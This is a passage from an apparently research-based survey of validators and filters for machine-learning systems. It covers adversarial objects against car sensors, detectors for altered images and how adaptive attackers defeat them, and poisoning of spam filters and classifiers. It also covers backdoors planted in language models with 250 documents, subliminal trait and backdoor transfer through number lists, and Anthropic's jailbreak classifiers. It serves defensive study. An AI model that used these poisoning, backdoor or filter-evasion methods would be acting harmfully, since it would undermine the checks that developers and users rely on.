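Random changes of about the same size made both networks miss the cone in only 8% of scenes, whereas the search succeeded in all of them. Tests on dented cones would therefore have shown that the second sensor helped against accidental damage, but would not have revealed how vulnerable the pair was to deliberately designed shapes. An object designed against one pair of networks also fooled the other pairs about 75% of the time, so keeping the networks secret would offer limited protection.

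Cao and colleagues lost access to their test vehicle, so their only full-size physical test covered lidar alone, and no real car drove at the cone. They also tested only systems that combine the two sensors' results by fixed rules, and did not determine how well the attack works when another network combines them.

None of the defences they tried was close to sufficient. Smoothing the inputs reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without making ordinary cones harder to detect, and retraining one camera network on altered objects reduced it to 69%. Cao and colleagues add that adaptive attackers are known to get around input changes such as smoothing. More cameras at other angles, or radar, might make the attacker's search harder, but radar also responds to shape and usually feeds another trained network. A separate emergency brake is closer to a Simplex supervisor, but Cao and colleagues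 cite tests in which the automatic brakes of popular cars failed to prevent 60% of crashes.

The two sensors work on different physical principles, but in both cases a trained network decided whether an object was in the way. A supervisor of Sha's kind would check only whether something solid lies within the stopping distance. DARPA reports a step in this direction by HRL Laboratories, whose software for a military vehicle separates lidar points on the ground from all others. The software is partly learned, but its developers verified that it has certain mathematical properties. It might have detected the cone without recognising it, though DARPA mentions no test against altered objects. A car that brakes for anything above the ground may also brake for a drifting plastic bag.

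Attacks described in later research threaten this simpler check too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, covers a 2023 study of attacks that remove real obstacles from lidar data. A supervisor can't measure an obstacle if its points are missing. Other researchers have made altered objects work more reliably against lidar, and a 2024 paper proposed a defence that detects such objects while the car is driving.

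### Aviation guidance in 2025 and 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover systems that learn from data. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics as the main areas. In June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to operations where the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). It took comments until 12 August. Neither document was binding at that point.

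In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) suggested that regulators ask applicants how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It also proposed that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. That gives companies a reason to build separate checks, but EASA did not specify how to establish that a check is independent.

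Paul and colleagues examine the problem in more detail, although their report is research, not FAA policy. Their hypothetical system steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. It has three cameras, each with its own network and an input filter that blocks images unlike the training data. They accept that a network may still produce a wrong output for an ordinary image that was not in its training data, and that a later component may have to catch the error. They also require developers to keep training data separate from the data used for certification, since a network tuned to the certification data might do well only on that data.

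For the later component, they propose an alarm when all three networks disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This has the same weakness that Knight and Leveson found in voting, since networks that make the same mistake agree with each other. The network in the study, trained on images from all conditions, had at least four times as much squared error at night as in any daytime condition. Three copies of it would probably all go wrong on the same dark runway, and the alarm might not sound.

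Blocking doubtful images during landing is not safe either. Paul and colleagues classify a complete loss of steering data in this phase as catastrophic, just like wrong data. A taxiing aircraft can stop when its monitors report low confidence, but an aircraft that has just touched down still needs steering.

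## Detectors for altered images

The input filters in Paul and colleagues' runway system block images that look unlike the training data. Adversarial examples are harder to filter because they look like ordinary images. By 2017 researchers had proposed many ways of training classifiers to label such images correctly, but most had failed. Several groups then tried building validators that only had to detect and reject altered images, which seemed easier.

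Researchers mostly tested their validators on three image collections. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. They measure an alteration by the largest change to any pixel, the number of pixels changed, or the Euclidean distance between the two images, which treats every pixel as a coordinate.

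### Three designs

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observed in *Feature Squeezing* that images contain much more detail than a classifier needs, which leaves an attacker room to hide changes. Their validator removes some of the detail and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

1. The system makes simplified copies of the image. One copy might have fewer shades of each colour, and another might replace each pixel with the median of its neighbours.
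2. The guarded model classifies the original and each copy, giving a probability for every class.
3. For each copy, the validator adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The total lies between 0 and 2.
4. If the largest total exceeds a threshold, the validator rejects the image.

Suppose the model gives a picture a 90% probability of being a cat and a 10% probability of being a dog, and smoothing the picture changes these to 20% and 80%. Each probability changes by 0.7, for a total difference of 1.4. This exceeds the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, so the validator would reject the picture. Xu and colleagues set the thresholds using only ordinary images, aiming for a false alarm rate below 5%.

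Different simplifications counter different attacks. Reducing MNIST digits to pure black and white raised the classifier's accuracy from 0% to 100% on images from an attack that limits the change to each pixel. It did nothing against an attack that changes a few pixels drastically, but median smoothing corrected about 60% of those images. The two methods together detected 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, compared with 90% for the better one alone. On CIFAR-10, a combination of three methods detected 84.5%, only slightly more than the 83.6% for smoothing alone. One reason may be that all three had to use the same threshold. Another is that some attacks were hard for every method to detect, and the combination detected only 21% of the images from one of the oldest and simplest attacks.

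*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) measures how far an image is from normal data. It uses autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input from a simpler internal representation. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary images should reproduce them well and unusual images badly, so MagNet rejects an image that differs too much from its reproduction. Another check, similar to feature squeezing, compares the guarded model's predictions for the image and the reproduction. These checks are meant to catch large alterations. If the image passes, the model receives the reproduction instead of the original, which tends to remove small alterations.

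MagNet rejected or correctly labelled more than 99% of altered MNIST images for nine of ten attacks when the attackers knew the classifier but not the defence. On CIFAR-10 the figure ranged from 76% to 100%, and adding MagNet lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images from 90.6% to 86.8%. When Xu and colleagues compared MagNet with feature squeezing at equal false alarm rates, MagNet detected more of the successful attacks on MNIST (96% versus 79%), and feature squeezing detected more on CIFAR-10 (62% versus 50%).

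A later design, dual filtering, puts one filter before the guarded model and another after it. The input filter applies a sequence of image operations, such as blurring and edge detection, to find the noise that attacks leave behind. A search program selects short, fast sequences that detect many attacks. The output filter applies an outlier test to the model's result. If the model labels an image "ship", the filter checks whether the model's internal representation of the image lies among those of known ships. The system varies the sequence and the outlier test from time to time so that an attacker cannot prepare for one fixed combination.

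The two filters in this scheme check for different things, which should make them less likely to miss the same altered images, but both still depend on the same picture. The scheme also adds images that pass both filters to a collection of clean images and retrains the output filter on it. An altered image that gets through once would then count as normal, and enough of them could lead the filter to accept more.

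### Ten detectors against an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some of the detectors were second networks that had learned to tell altered images from ordinary ones, while others relied on statistical tests or on blurring the input. Carlini and Wagner varied what the attacker knew:

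- An unaware attacker does not know that there is a detector.
- A fully informed attacker knows the detector and all its parameters.
- A partly informed attacker knows the design and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the unaware attacker. The fully informed attacker defeated all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. On CIFAR-10, the altered images still looked identical to the originals.

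Gong and colleagues built one of the ten detectors, a separate network trained on both ordinary and altered images. It detected 98% of altered MNIST digits from an attacker unaware of the detector. A fully informed attacker got past it every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier. On CIFAR-10 it performed poorly even against an unaware attacker, because detecting 70% of the altered images meant rejecting 40% of the ordinary ones.

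The detectors mostly picked up a by-product of the attack programs used in testing, rather than the essential difference between altered and natural images that their designers had assumed existed. An attacker who knows which feature a detector relies on can avoid producing it. Making the detector a separate component adds little protection. Meng and Chen point out that an informed attacker can treat a classifier and its defence as one larger classifier, which will have adversarial examples unless it matches human judgement on every input. When they gave an attack access to MagNet's substitution step, with the detectors switched off, accuracy on altered images dropped to almost zero.

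Gong's detector therefore missed 2% or 100% of altered images, depending on what the attacker knew. A designer who used the 2% in the formula for joint misses would have got a reassuring result, but it would have applied only to attackers who were not trying to evade the detector.

### Combining weak detectors

Combining weak detectors does not reliably stop an attacker who knows the whole defence. He, Wei and colleagues tested three combinations in *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong* (2017): feature squeezing with two kinds of simplification, another defence whose parts were meant to complement each other, and a set of three unrelated detectors. In all three cases, the attacker found small changes to images that got past every part of the defence at once. The extra parts did slow the search. According to Xu and colleagues, the attack on feature squeezing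 took about 20 seconds per MNIST image, some 60 times as long as the ordinary attack.

Xu et al. disputed the result for feature squeezing. He et al. had reported that their attack succeeded on every image against an earlier version of the detector, which had a threshold of about 0.31. With the current threshold of 0.0029 and a different classifier, the same attack succeeded on 68% of images, or on 24% to 44% when it had to produce a particular wrong label. Many of the resulting digits looked obviously wrong, and in a typical one the most altered pixel had changed by about 80% of the full range. When Xu et al. limited all changes to 30% of the range, a limit that many researchers use, only 1% of the altered images still worked.

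The last figure probably overstates the defence's strength, because trimming an image after the search has finished is a weaker test than searching within the limit from the start. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that stronger settings of existing attacks got past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

Varying the defence at random makes the attacker do more work, but the attacker can plan for it. Xu and colleagues tried a randomly chosen cutoff between black and white, which reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three possible cutoffs raised it to about 47%, although the images became more distorted.

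After 2017, researchers increasingly tested new defences against attackers who knew how the defences worked. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences whose developers had attempted such tests, mostly on CIFAR-10. Attacks designed with full knowledge of each defence got around all thirteen. The developers' own attacks had often been too complicated or aimed at the wrong part of the defence. Anderson's 1972 complaint about tiger teams applies here too, since a failed attack may only show that the tester did not try the right thing.

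### Why the same image fools different models

The partly informed attacker in Carlini and Wagner's study never saw the real detector. The attacker trained a substitute in the same way on different data, found images that fooled it, and used them on the original. This works because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that images made to fool one model often fool another that does the same task, even if the two were trained on different datasets. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) calls this perhaps their most surprising property. Papernot and colleagues showed that commercial services were also vulnerable. They trained a substitute using only the labels that an online image classifier returned, and images made to fool the substitute also fooled the service 84% of the time.

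Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offered an explanation for why the same altered image can mislead different classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Images contain patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice, and a tiny change can reverse them. A classifier trained only to be accurate uses these patterns because they help it predict the label. Another classifier trained on similar data will learn many of the same patterns, so a change that reverses them misleads both.

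In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered ordinary training images so that a classifier misidentified them, then relabelled each image with the classifier's mistaken answer. To a person, the new labels looked like nonsense, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as birds. Yet a new classifier trained only on these images correctly labelled 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would give 10%. Only the tiny alterations connected the images to their new labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that really do predict the class. Ilyas and colleagues also found that the kinds of network that learned most from such a collection tended to be fooled most often by altered images made for a different network.

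In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, these altered images are hard inputs made by an attacker. Two networks built by different people with different architectures can still fail on the same ones, because both learned from similar pictures. A validator trained on similar data may rely on the same fragile patterns as the model it protects.

However, an attack that defeats one autoencoder does not always defeat another. Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders with a penalty for resembling one another. An attack aimed at one of them reduced accuracy to about zero when MagNet used that autoencoder, but accuracy stayed above 90% when it used any of the others. With a random choice among the eight, accuracy was about 81%. The attack in this test made only the smallest changes needed, and Meng and Chen note that attacks with larger changes transfer better. If MagNet chose again for every submission, an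 attacker who sent the same image ten times would have a 74% chance of having it checked by the vulnerable autoencoder at least once. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses"* reported that MagNet was not robust even when the attacker did not know the autoencoders' parameters.

Some attacks did not require the attacker to know that MagNet was in use. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) describes a finding that MagNet was less effective against an attack that limits the sum of all pixel changes, a measure that MagNet's designers had not included in their tests.

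### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

By 2020 the record suggested that detecting altered images was not much easier than classifying them correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved a version of this. In the paper, a detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either labels it correctly or rejects it. Tramèr showed how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

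Suppose an attacker has moved an original image x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. The classifier first runs the detector on x̂ and uses the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives that image.

1. The search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.
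2. Whatever the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x.
3. The detector never gives a wrong label within ε of x, so the label is correct.

The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. This detector may reject more ordinary images, though, because the classifier is not robust on all of them.

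Tramèr used the result to check published claims. For example, a detector that is 90% robust on CIFAR-10 against pixel changes of up to 8/255 (8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255) would imply a classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255, when the best classifier of the time managed about 79%. Twelve of fourteen published detectors implied a classifier more robust than any known. The ImageNet results for feature squeezing implied 67% robustness where the best classifier reached 54%, and a CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues implied 75% where the best reached 30%. Raghuram and colleagues had claimed robustness on MNIST to changes larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

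Most of these papers tested only fixed attacks but treated the results as if they covered every attack. A detector that passes Tramèr's check can still be defeated. Roth and colleagues made one of the two claims that did not exceed the best classifiers, but Tramèr and Carlini's group had already defeated their detector along with twelve other defences.

The classifier in the theorem is impractical, because its search through neighbouring images would take far too long. A good detector could therefore exist without a good practical classifier, if unlimited computing time made robust classification much easier. Tramèr knows of no way to exploit this and cites evidence that training data limits robustness more than computation does. The proof requires a true measure of distance, which must satisfy the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a patch's size does not, so the proof does not cover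 an attacker who sticks a patch on an object.

Detectors can also handle changes twice as large as classifiers can. Provably robust defences show about this ratio. The best provable classifier on CIFAR-10 that Tramèr considered was 39% robust at 4/255, and a provable detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues was 37% robust at 8/255. This advantage helps a system that can safely stop when it rejects an image, but not one that can't, such as an aircraft that has just touched down.

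### Image robustness since then

Progress on robust classification has been slow. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, about three percentage points better than the previous record. The best ordinary classifiers, which are not built to resist attacks, label close to 100% of unaltered images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that larger models and more data would raise robust accuracy to a plateau of about 90%, but that reaching it would take an impractical amount of resources. By this standard, a detector that Lee and colleagues published in 2018 still looks too good. Its claimed 81% at 20/255 implies a classifier that is 81% robust at 10/255, a higher score against larger changes than the 2024 record.

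In 2025 Vassilev and colleagues named three kinds of defence that had remained effective against adversarial examples. Adversarial training adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and picks the most common label, and formal verification proves that no small change can alter the label. All three make the classifier more robust. As of 2026, no separate detector seems to have a comparable reputation.

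Much of the research has moved to language models. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that a decade of work had made little progress even on small changes to images. They expect progress on language models to be harder, because nobody can define the permitted changes or the harmful outputs as precisely.

Robustness to tiny pixel changes may also matter less in practice than the number of papers about it suggests. Evtimov and colleagues found that most attackers of deployed systems cannot edit individual pixels, and that attackers who can edit them have no reason to keep their changes small. An attacker might instead project a false stop sign onto the road. In the systems Evtimov and colleagues examined, vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model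 failed to stop an invalid input, later models received data they were never meant to handle.

In video, physical adversarial objects fooled the classifier in some frames but not in others, so a label that keeps changing could be a sign of an attack. An attacker who knew of such a check would need an object that fools the classifier from every angle and distance in the video, which is harder than fooling it with a single image.

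## Filters on training data

A spam filter that keeps learning from new mail also learns from whatever spammers send it. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack that uses this against SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate email, turns the counts into a score for the word, and combines the scores of the words in a new message. The victim correctly labels the attack emails as spam, but they also contain tens of thousands of ordinary words, which SpamBayes then treats as signs of spam.

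With about 100 attack emails in a training set of 10,000, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate email, and most users would have switched it off. A narrower version of the attack targets a single future message. For example, a dishonest contractor might send spam full of a competitor's product and staff names so that the competitor's bid never reaches the client's inbox. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email could change its classification 60% of the time.

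### Testing each email before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed protecting SpamBayes with a validator called "reject on negative impact", which selects the emails the model may learn from.

1. Draw 20 emails for training and 50 for testing from the existing mail.
2. Train one small filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many more of the 50 test emails the second filter gets wrong.
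4. Repeat with new draws, five times in all, and discard the candidate if the average harm exceeds a threshold.

Every dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate emails the small filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these values caught every dictionary email without a false alarm. The test was small and preliminary, with 120 ordinary spam emails and 15 repetitions of each of seven attack variants. The validator could not tell the narrower attack from ordinary spam, because the targeted email had not arrived yet and so was not among the 50 test emails.

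The method also depends on the emails it tests with. Nelson and colleagues drew them from the same unchecked pool that SpamBayes was going to learn from. If 5% of that pool were already dictionary emails, a draw of 20 would contain at least one 64% of the time. The small filter would then be damaged before the candidate was added, so another dictionary email would appear to do less harm. To avoid this, the defender needs test emails that the attacker could not have influenced, and has to update them as legitimate email changes.

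Nelson and colleagues also tried recalculating the score at which SpamBayes calls a message spam, instead of checking individual emails. This kept legitimate email out of the spam folder, but SpamBayes marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the mail.

### A clean centre and a poisoned one

Retraining for every candidate is slow. A faster filter treats each example as a point, with pixel values or word counts as its coordinates, and discards points far from the centre of their class. The centre is the average of all points with the same label. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied two such filters used together. The sphere filter discards points beyond a certain distance from their class centre in any direction. The slab filter measures distance only along the line through the centres of the two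 classes.

The data used to compute the centre matters most. Suppose 100 clean examples average 0 on some measurement, and the filter discards anything more than 3 from the centre. If an attacker plants 30 examples at 3.9, a filter centred on 0 discards them all. But if the defender computes the centre from all 130 examples, it moves to 30 × 3.9 / 130, or 0.9. The planted examples are then exactly 3 from the centre, so the filter keeps them. With only five planted examples, the attacker could place them no further out than 3.15 without the filter discarding them.

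The slab filter is easier to subvert, because moving a centre also turns the line along which the filter measures. Suppose the clean centres of classes A and B are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), A has 100 clean examples, and the slab filter accepts points up to 1 from their class centre along the line. An attacker plants 30 examples labelled A at (−2, 4). These are 3 from A's clean centre along the line, so a filter that uses the clean centres discards them. If the defender includes them in the average, A's centre moves to about (0.31, 0.92), the line tilts by about 35 degrees, and the planted examples are only about 0.1 from the new centre along it. They also pass a sphere filter of radius 4 around the new centre.

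For filters with clean centres, Steinhardt and colleagues calculated an approximate upper limit on the damage that any attack could do. Let ε be the number of planted examples per clean one, and let the loss be the penalty that training tries to minimise. For any fixed model θ,

clean loss of the trained model ≤ clean loss of θ + ε × (largest loss of θ on any point the filter accepts)

1. Training minimises the total loss on clean and planted examples, so the trained model's total is no higher than the total for θ.
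2. The planted examples have passed the filter, so θ's loss on each of them is at most its largest loss on any accepted point.
3. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean examples alone is no higher than its total.

The defender then searches for the θ that minimizes the right-hand side. The limit is low if some model does well on the clean data and not too badly on anything the filter accepts. It holds if new data resemble the clean training data and discarding some clean examples changes little. The method works for simple models such as linear classifiers but not for training a whole neural network.

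With 30 planted examples per 100 clean ones, the certified limit on the error rate was 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s (MNIST-1-7) and 10% for telling dogs from fish (Dogfish). No attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the error above 4%. The same filters did much worse on IMDB, a collection of reviews to sort into positive and negative. Adding 3% planted data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the centres were clean. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, which gave the attacker a lot of room to move points within the accepted region.

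When the filter used centres computed from the poisoned data, adding 30% planted data raised the error from about 1% on each dataset to 40% on the digits and 22% on Dogfish. With up to 5% planted data, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both datasets were safe. A real defender rarely knows the true centres, although a sample checked by hand might give a close estimate.

### One attack against five filters

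A defender could also combine filters that define "unusual" differently. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks designed to get past five such filters. Two were the sphere and slab filters. The third discarded points that a model trained on all the data fitted badly, the fourth discarded points that did not follow the main patterns of variation in the data, and the fifth discarded points far from their five nearest neighbours. Each filter removed 5% of the examples in each class, and the attacker could add at most 3%.

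The attacks combined two methods. The attacker used a computer search to look for the most damaging points that the sphere and slab filters would accept, since the centres of these filters barely move when only 3% of the data is planted. To get past the other three filters, the attacker placed the planted points close together. A point with many planted neighbours doesn't look isolated, and a model is more likely to fit a cluster than a single odd point. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering doesn't weaken the attack against common linear classifiers, because two distinct points, one per class, can do as much damage as any larger variety. Adding a little random noise to the points prevents the defender from just deleting duplicates.

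| Data | Error without planted data | Error with 3% planted data |
|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam or legitimate email) | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB (positive or negative review) | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish (dog or fish) | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 (digit 1 or 7) | 0.7% | little change |

Koh and colleagues ran the filters one at a time and counted only the damage that an attack did against every one of them. The sphere filter was essential, because without it a few extreme points could change the model arbitrarily. The slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points, and on the Enron emails so did the filter for badly fitted points. The attacks would have been just as effective without the other two filters. All five filters learned what was normal from the same contaminated data, so their different formulas gave less protection than one might expect.

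Earlier attacks, designed without regard to such defences, failed against these filters. A defender who had tested only against those attacks would have overestimated the filters, as happened with detectors for altered images. However, Koh and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, which real attackers seldom have. They also assumed that nobody reads the data. A planted email was only a list of word counts, which might not match any sentence a person would write.

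### Two hundred and fifty documents

Developers of large language models cannot read all their training data, and much of it comes from websites that strangers can edit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning a model takes far less text than the billions of words that would make up 3% of the data. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

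The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The documents were meant to create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains the trigger. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise write normally.

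Poisoning the training data with 100 documents failed, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this did not weaken the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents made up about one in 620,000 training tokens (0.00016%).

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model through a shorter round of training on selected examples. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

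A filter that looks for phrases or sources with an unusually large share of the data would find almost nothing when planted text makes up one token in 620,000. Reject on negative impact would not work well either. Even a hundred planted documents have no measurable effect, so a single one has none, and a backdoored model behaves normally on test text without the trigger.

Filters that judge each document separately can still help by forcing the attacker to plant more of them. If a filter misses 10% of planted documents, an attacker who needs 250 of them in the training data must plant about 2,500. A second filter with the same miss rate would raise this to 25,000 if the filters' misses were independent, but only to about 5,400 if their misses had a correlation of φ = 0.4. These figures assume that the attacker plants documents of many kinds. An attacker who finds a kind that both filters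 miss needs to plant only 250.

False alarms do less harm here than in live traffic, because no user is waiting for the discarded document. A filter that wrongly removed 0.1% of the 13-billion-parameter model's data would discard 260 million clean tokens to remove 420,000 planted ones, but the loss would probably not harm the model.

Souly and colleagues did not test any data filters, and the random tokens in their documents might be easy to spot. They also did not test whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also mention a method by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model a response to a secret prompt without including that prompt in the training data, so a filter searching for the prompt could not catch it.

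### Traits that pass through numbers

Every filter described so far checks the examples for problems. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which the examples look completely harmless. They called it subliminal learning.

1. The experimenters instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, for example.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, or that has the wrong format.
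4. The experimenters fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student often names the teacher's favourite. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per teacher and the open model Qwen2.5-7B. In the best case with the model's default instructions, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The effect depends a good deal on the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students whose teachers preferred owls named the owl as their favourite animal 9% of the time, while students whose teachers preferred crimson named that colour 65% of the time.

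Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Let the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and let a small training step change the teacher's parameters by Δ. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. If the student takes a small step to bring its output closer to the teacher's, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this direction agrees with Δ, multiply the two:

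Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length is never negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher's change, Δ, and usually moves it closer. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. The argument requires that each parameter have the same function in both models. If the student started from different parameters, there would be no reason for its change to point in the same direction as Δ.

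This fits the evidence, noted in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), that the effect is most consistent when both models come from the same base model. But the paper also cites Draganov and colleagues, who found that traits can pass between different base models when the teacher's answers cover a broad range of subjects. Generating training data with another company's model is therefore a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee that traits won't pass.

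The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect weakened or disappeared when this set was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. Students trained with Qwen's default instructions mentioned wolves at most 13% of the time when tested without them. When the instructions called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9%. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. An attacker who cannot control how the victim fine-tunes a model would have trouble relying on it.

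### What a filter would have to look for

The signal in the numbers is at least partly statistical. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) counted how often a teacher began its answers with each number, then replaced every number in the training lists with a random draw from those counts, which destroyed any other pattern. On small models, the altered lists still transmitted between 40% and 92% of the original effect. No single list would look suspicious to a filter, because the information is in how often ordinary numbers appear across the whole collection. A defender could look for a shift in those frequencies, but only by comparing them with another form of clean reference data, lists from the same model without the trait.

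Nief and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schrodi and colleagues compared the teacher with the student to find the points in the lists where the two would predict different tokens. When the student's training skipped those tokens, the effect vanished. But this method requires access to the teacher, which an attacker who supplies poisoned data is unlikely to provide.

A model can also pass more serious traits than a favourite animal to another model through lists of numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model with a backdoor that made it answer in French after a female name. Student models picked up the backdoor from number lists that contained neither names nor French. In one version they learned from 90,000 lists with the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, and in another from 4.5 million lists without the probabilities. The second version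 is closer to a realistic attack, because someone who downloads a dataset usually gets only the text, but it used fifty times as much data.

Testing a student model after training may not reveal what it has learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also tested students whose teachers hated owls or crimson. These students almost never named either as a favourite, but their internal representations of unrelated images had shifted towards the trait about as much as those of students whose teachers loved it.

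Researchers have also tested filters on poisoned data made of ordinary text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined an attack in which planted examples make a fine-tuned model reveal proprietary data. About 2% of the examples were poisoned. Three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each example separately did poorly, and most configurations found no poisoned examples.

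*Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences, one of which used GPT-5.1-mini as a judge. In the basic version, the judge searched 1,000 examples for suspicious themes and then removed the examples that matched them. In the other version, the experimenters gave the judge information that few defenders would have: the target of the attack, how it worked, which model had written the data, and samples of more obvious poison. The paper reports that poisoning can survive defences of this kind.

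## Anthropic's classifiers on the inputs and outputs of Claude

A developer who cannot rely on filtering the training data can still check the finished model's inputs and outputs. Inan, Upasani and colleagues introduced an early public guard model for this purpose, Llama Guard, in *Llama Guard* (2023). *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks through Chain of Thought* (2024) describes it as a version of Llama 2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify prompts and responses as two separate tasks. An operator can give it a new policy in its instructions without fully retraining it. But both checks use the same parameters, so if Llama Guard fails to recognise a topic in a prompt, it may also miss it in a response.

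Anthropic trained one guard model for the inputs of its Claude language models and another for the outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the work, which aimed mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that work on most questions in a field such as chemical or biological weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues argued that a non-expert would need detailed, reliable answers to many questions to build such a weapon. A trick that extracts a single answer is therefore much less dangerous than one that works nearly every time.

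### Training text written from rules

The system starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that define which content is allowed. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, but helping someone purify restricted chemicals is not. Anthropic turned the rules into training data in several steps.

1. A language model without safety training wrote questions for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
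2. Another model removed any examples in which the first had refused by accident.
3. Anthropic translated and paraphrased the examples, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model that had read descriptions of known jailbreaks invented new ones.
5. Anthropic added harmless text from outside contractors, to reduce false alarms.

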